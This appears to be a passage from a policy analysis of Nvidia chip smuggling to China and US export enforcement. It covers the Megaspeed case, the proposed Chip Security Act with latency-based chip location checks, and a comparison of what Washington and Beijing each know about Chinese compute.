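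Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025. In the following months, Megaspeed still received more than $800 million of technology containing Nvidia chips, according to shipping records cited in The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. The 74 Blackwell servers in the Taiwanese smuggling case were worth nearly $40 million, or about $540,000 each. At that price, $800 million would buy roughly 12,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 30,000 H100s, which is almost enough for a frontier training run. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations has asked whether the ban covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries.

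BIS agents had to send their requests to Nvidia through Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, or get his approval, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*. In late 2025 the Justice Department asked the agents to pause. BIS says it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book". Other agencies had proposed blacklisting Megaspeed, but Commerce didn't act, according to IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm Linked to Jensen Huang*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there were four such agencies and that Commerce "has the pen", according to *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) on RedState, a conservative American site.

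The Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed on 23 November 2026. Megaspeed says inspections by American and Malaysian authorities and by Nvidia found no violations, according to NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened*. Washington, like Beijing, has evidently had trouble getting its agencies to act together on what one of them suspects.

American officials also relied on what Nvidia told them for much of what they knew. In spring 2025 four Nvidia executives assured Gregory Allen, then a think-tank researcher, that the company's checks prevented smuggling. Only about three dozen of its 42,000 employees worked on trade compliance. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to a Senate committee that its chips had reached China through "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges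 Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He also said Megaspeed had blocked some attempts to inspect shipments.

BIS has few resources to check such claims itself. Congress gave it about $191 million for fiscal year 2024 to cover licensing and enforcement for all kinds of goods. That is 1.4% of the $13.3 billion in Nvidia hardware contracts that Megaspeed recorded. In 2023, CNAS researchers found that BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Both figures are old, and BIS may have grown since.

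### Checking where a chip is

Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that some AI data centres outside the United States would have to use software that verifies their chips' location and identity. According to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*, Nvidia's technology for detecting diversion is called Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

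Congress may make such checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track advanced chips and tell the government if they suspect that any have reached banned users, according to *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026). The Commerce Department could choose among methods including site inspections, signed statements from companies, and signals from the chips themselves, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026).

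The last method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is within 200 kilometres. A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a chip is in or near Johor. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds, and a smuggler could delay it but not speed it up.

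The method works only while a chip is connected and its key is secret. If a smuggler unplugs a server, Washington learns that it is missing but not where it went. The bill describes inspections as "periodic", and Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that owners could move hardware in time for a visit they expect. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case support this objection.

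Rehman, who has no legal training, quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the law takes effect to require tracking for chips that are exported or transferred. The requirement would therefore not cover most of the smuggled chips already in China.

The Semiconductor Industry Association calls the tracking requirements untested and "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, but never put that in writing. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill includes the act, though the administration had not endorsed it by 11 November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Congress was still considering it on 3 December,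 according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, puts the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures will pass at up to 65%.

Beijing would probably resist location tracking on licensed chips inside China, as its complaint about the H20 suggests, because the tracking would let Washington confirm that each chip was still where its buyer said it would be.

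### Who is better placed, by type of compute

The table shows which government is better placed to answer each question. The entries are inferences from the records and powers described in this and earlier sections, not from what either government has said it knows.

| Compute | How many? | Where? | Who controls it? | What for? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed Nvidia chips | Both | Beijing | Beijing | Beijing |
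| Smuggled chips | Neither has a reliable total | Beijing, if it searches | Beijing, if it searches | Beijing, once it finds the hall |
| Rented foreign chips | Washington | Washington | Washington, through providers; Beijing, if the developer tells it | Neither, without the developer's logs |
| Ascend chips | Beijing | Beijing | Beijing | Beijing |

Both governments count licensed chips, Washington as exports and Beijing as imports. Once the chips are in China, Beijing has the advantage because it can send inspectors to data centres and compel the owners to explain their contracts.

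The two governments have different evidence about the smuggling trade. Washington can get the makers' ledgers and evidence from prosecutions, so it knows more about how chips left the lawful supply chain. Beijing has import declarations, tax invoices and loan filings, which could help trace where the chips went. Even a perfect American list of missing chips would include some still in Malaysia or in a warehouse.

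Washington's advantage is clearest for chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, because foreign data centres need American chips and host governments often cooperate with Washington. Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data-centre capacity in Johor, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times. But Washington's information has gaps here too. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports a CBS News finding that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. A sale inside the United States normally needs no export licence, so licence records would not show how those companies first bought the chips.

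American officials seem to know least about Huawei's output, while Chinese officials could ask the company. Kessler told a House committee in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The Wall Street Journal's later figures imply about 750,000. The two estimates may count different models or treat stockpiled parts differently, but a nearly fourfold gap is too large to judge how much China can train from the official one.

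### Does Washington know more overall?

The main evidence that Washington sees more than Beijing is that it has said more in public. US officials have named companies, described smuggling routes and said that DeepSeek's chips are in a particular region, while Chinese officials have said almost nothing. But Beijing has reasons to keep quiet, and may know a great deal that it hasn't disclosed.

There is also evidence against the idea that Washington sees more. The highest outside estimates of the smuggled stock are more than five times the lowest, which is a reason to avoid confident claims. But these estimates come from private researchers, and American agencies may have a better, secret figure. The Huawei estimate is stronger evidence because it came from the responsible official.

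The way investigators found hardware inside China also suggests that Beijing sees more than Washington. Bloomberg and C4ADS used loan filings, investment approvals and public tenders, and *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) also relied on records. American agencies may already have known about some of these sites and kept quiet to protect a source. But the documents came from China's own administrative system, and Chinese ministries can also read its unpublished records.

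Washington probably knows more today about where Nvidia's chips were sold and which ones Chinese companies rent abroad. Beijing knows more about Ascend chips and could learn far more than Washington about anything inside China. It is unclear which government now knows more about smuggled chips, because Washington has investigated them more but Beijing has had better access to evidence.

### If the two governments compared figures

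In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Neither is known to have offered figures on compute, and both would reveal something by doing so.

Even a single certified national total from Beijing would be revealing. China's published total for the end of 2025 exceeds Epoch AI's count of lawful and Chinese-made chips by about 400,000 H100-equivalents. If Washington asked about the difference now, Beijing could answer that the two counts use different methods. It could no longer use that excuse if it certified a total and explained how officials had reached it.

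A breakdown by model would reveal still more, since any Blackwells in it would suggest smuggling. A count of Ascend chips would help Washington estimate the output of Huawei's foundries, which it wants to restrict. Declarations of chips rented abroad could show which data centres have broken the November rule.

Washington would have to show where its information came from. If it disputed a Chinese total by naming an undeclared site, Beijing could look for the informant or intercepted message behind the claim. A list of missing serial numbers would help Chinese officials search their own filings, but traders would also learn from it which shipments investigators had noticed. Nvidia and its customers would object to sharing sales records, and American law restricts what officials can disclose from licence files.

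The governments could reduce these drawbacks by writing down their totals in advance and exchanging them at the same moment, so that neither could adjust its figure to match the other's. They could also start with the H200, the one chip for which both already have counts. If, for example, Washington had recorded 110,000 H200s leaving for China and Beijing had let in 60,000, the other 50,000 should be in Hong Kong, where officials could count them.
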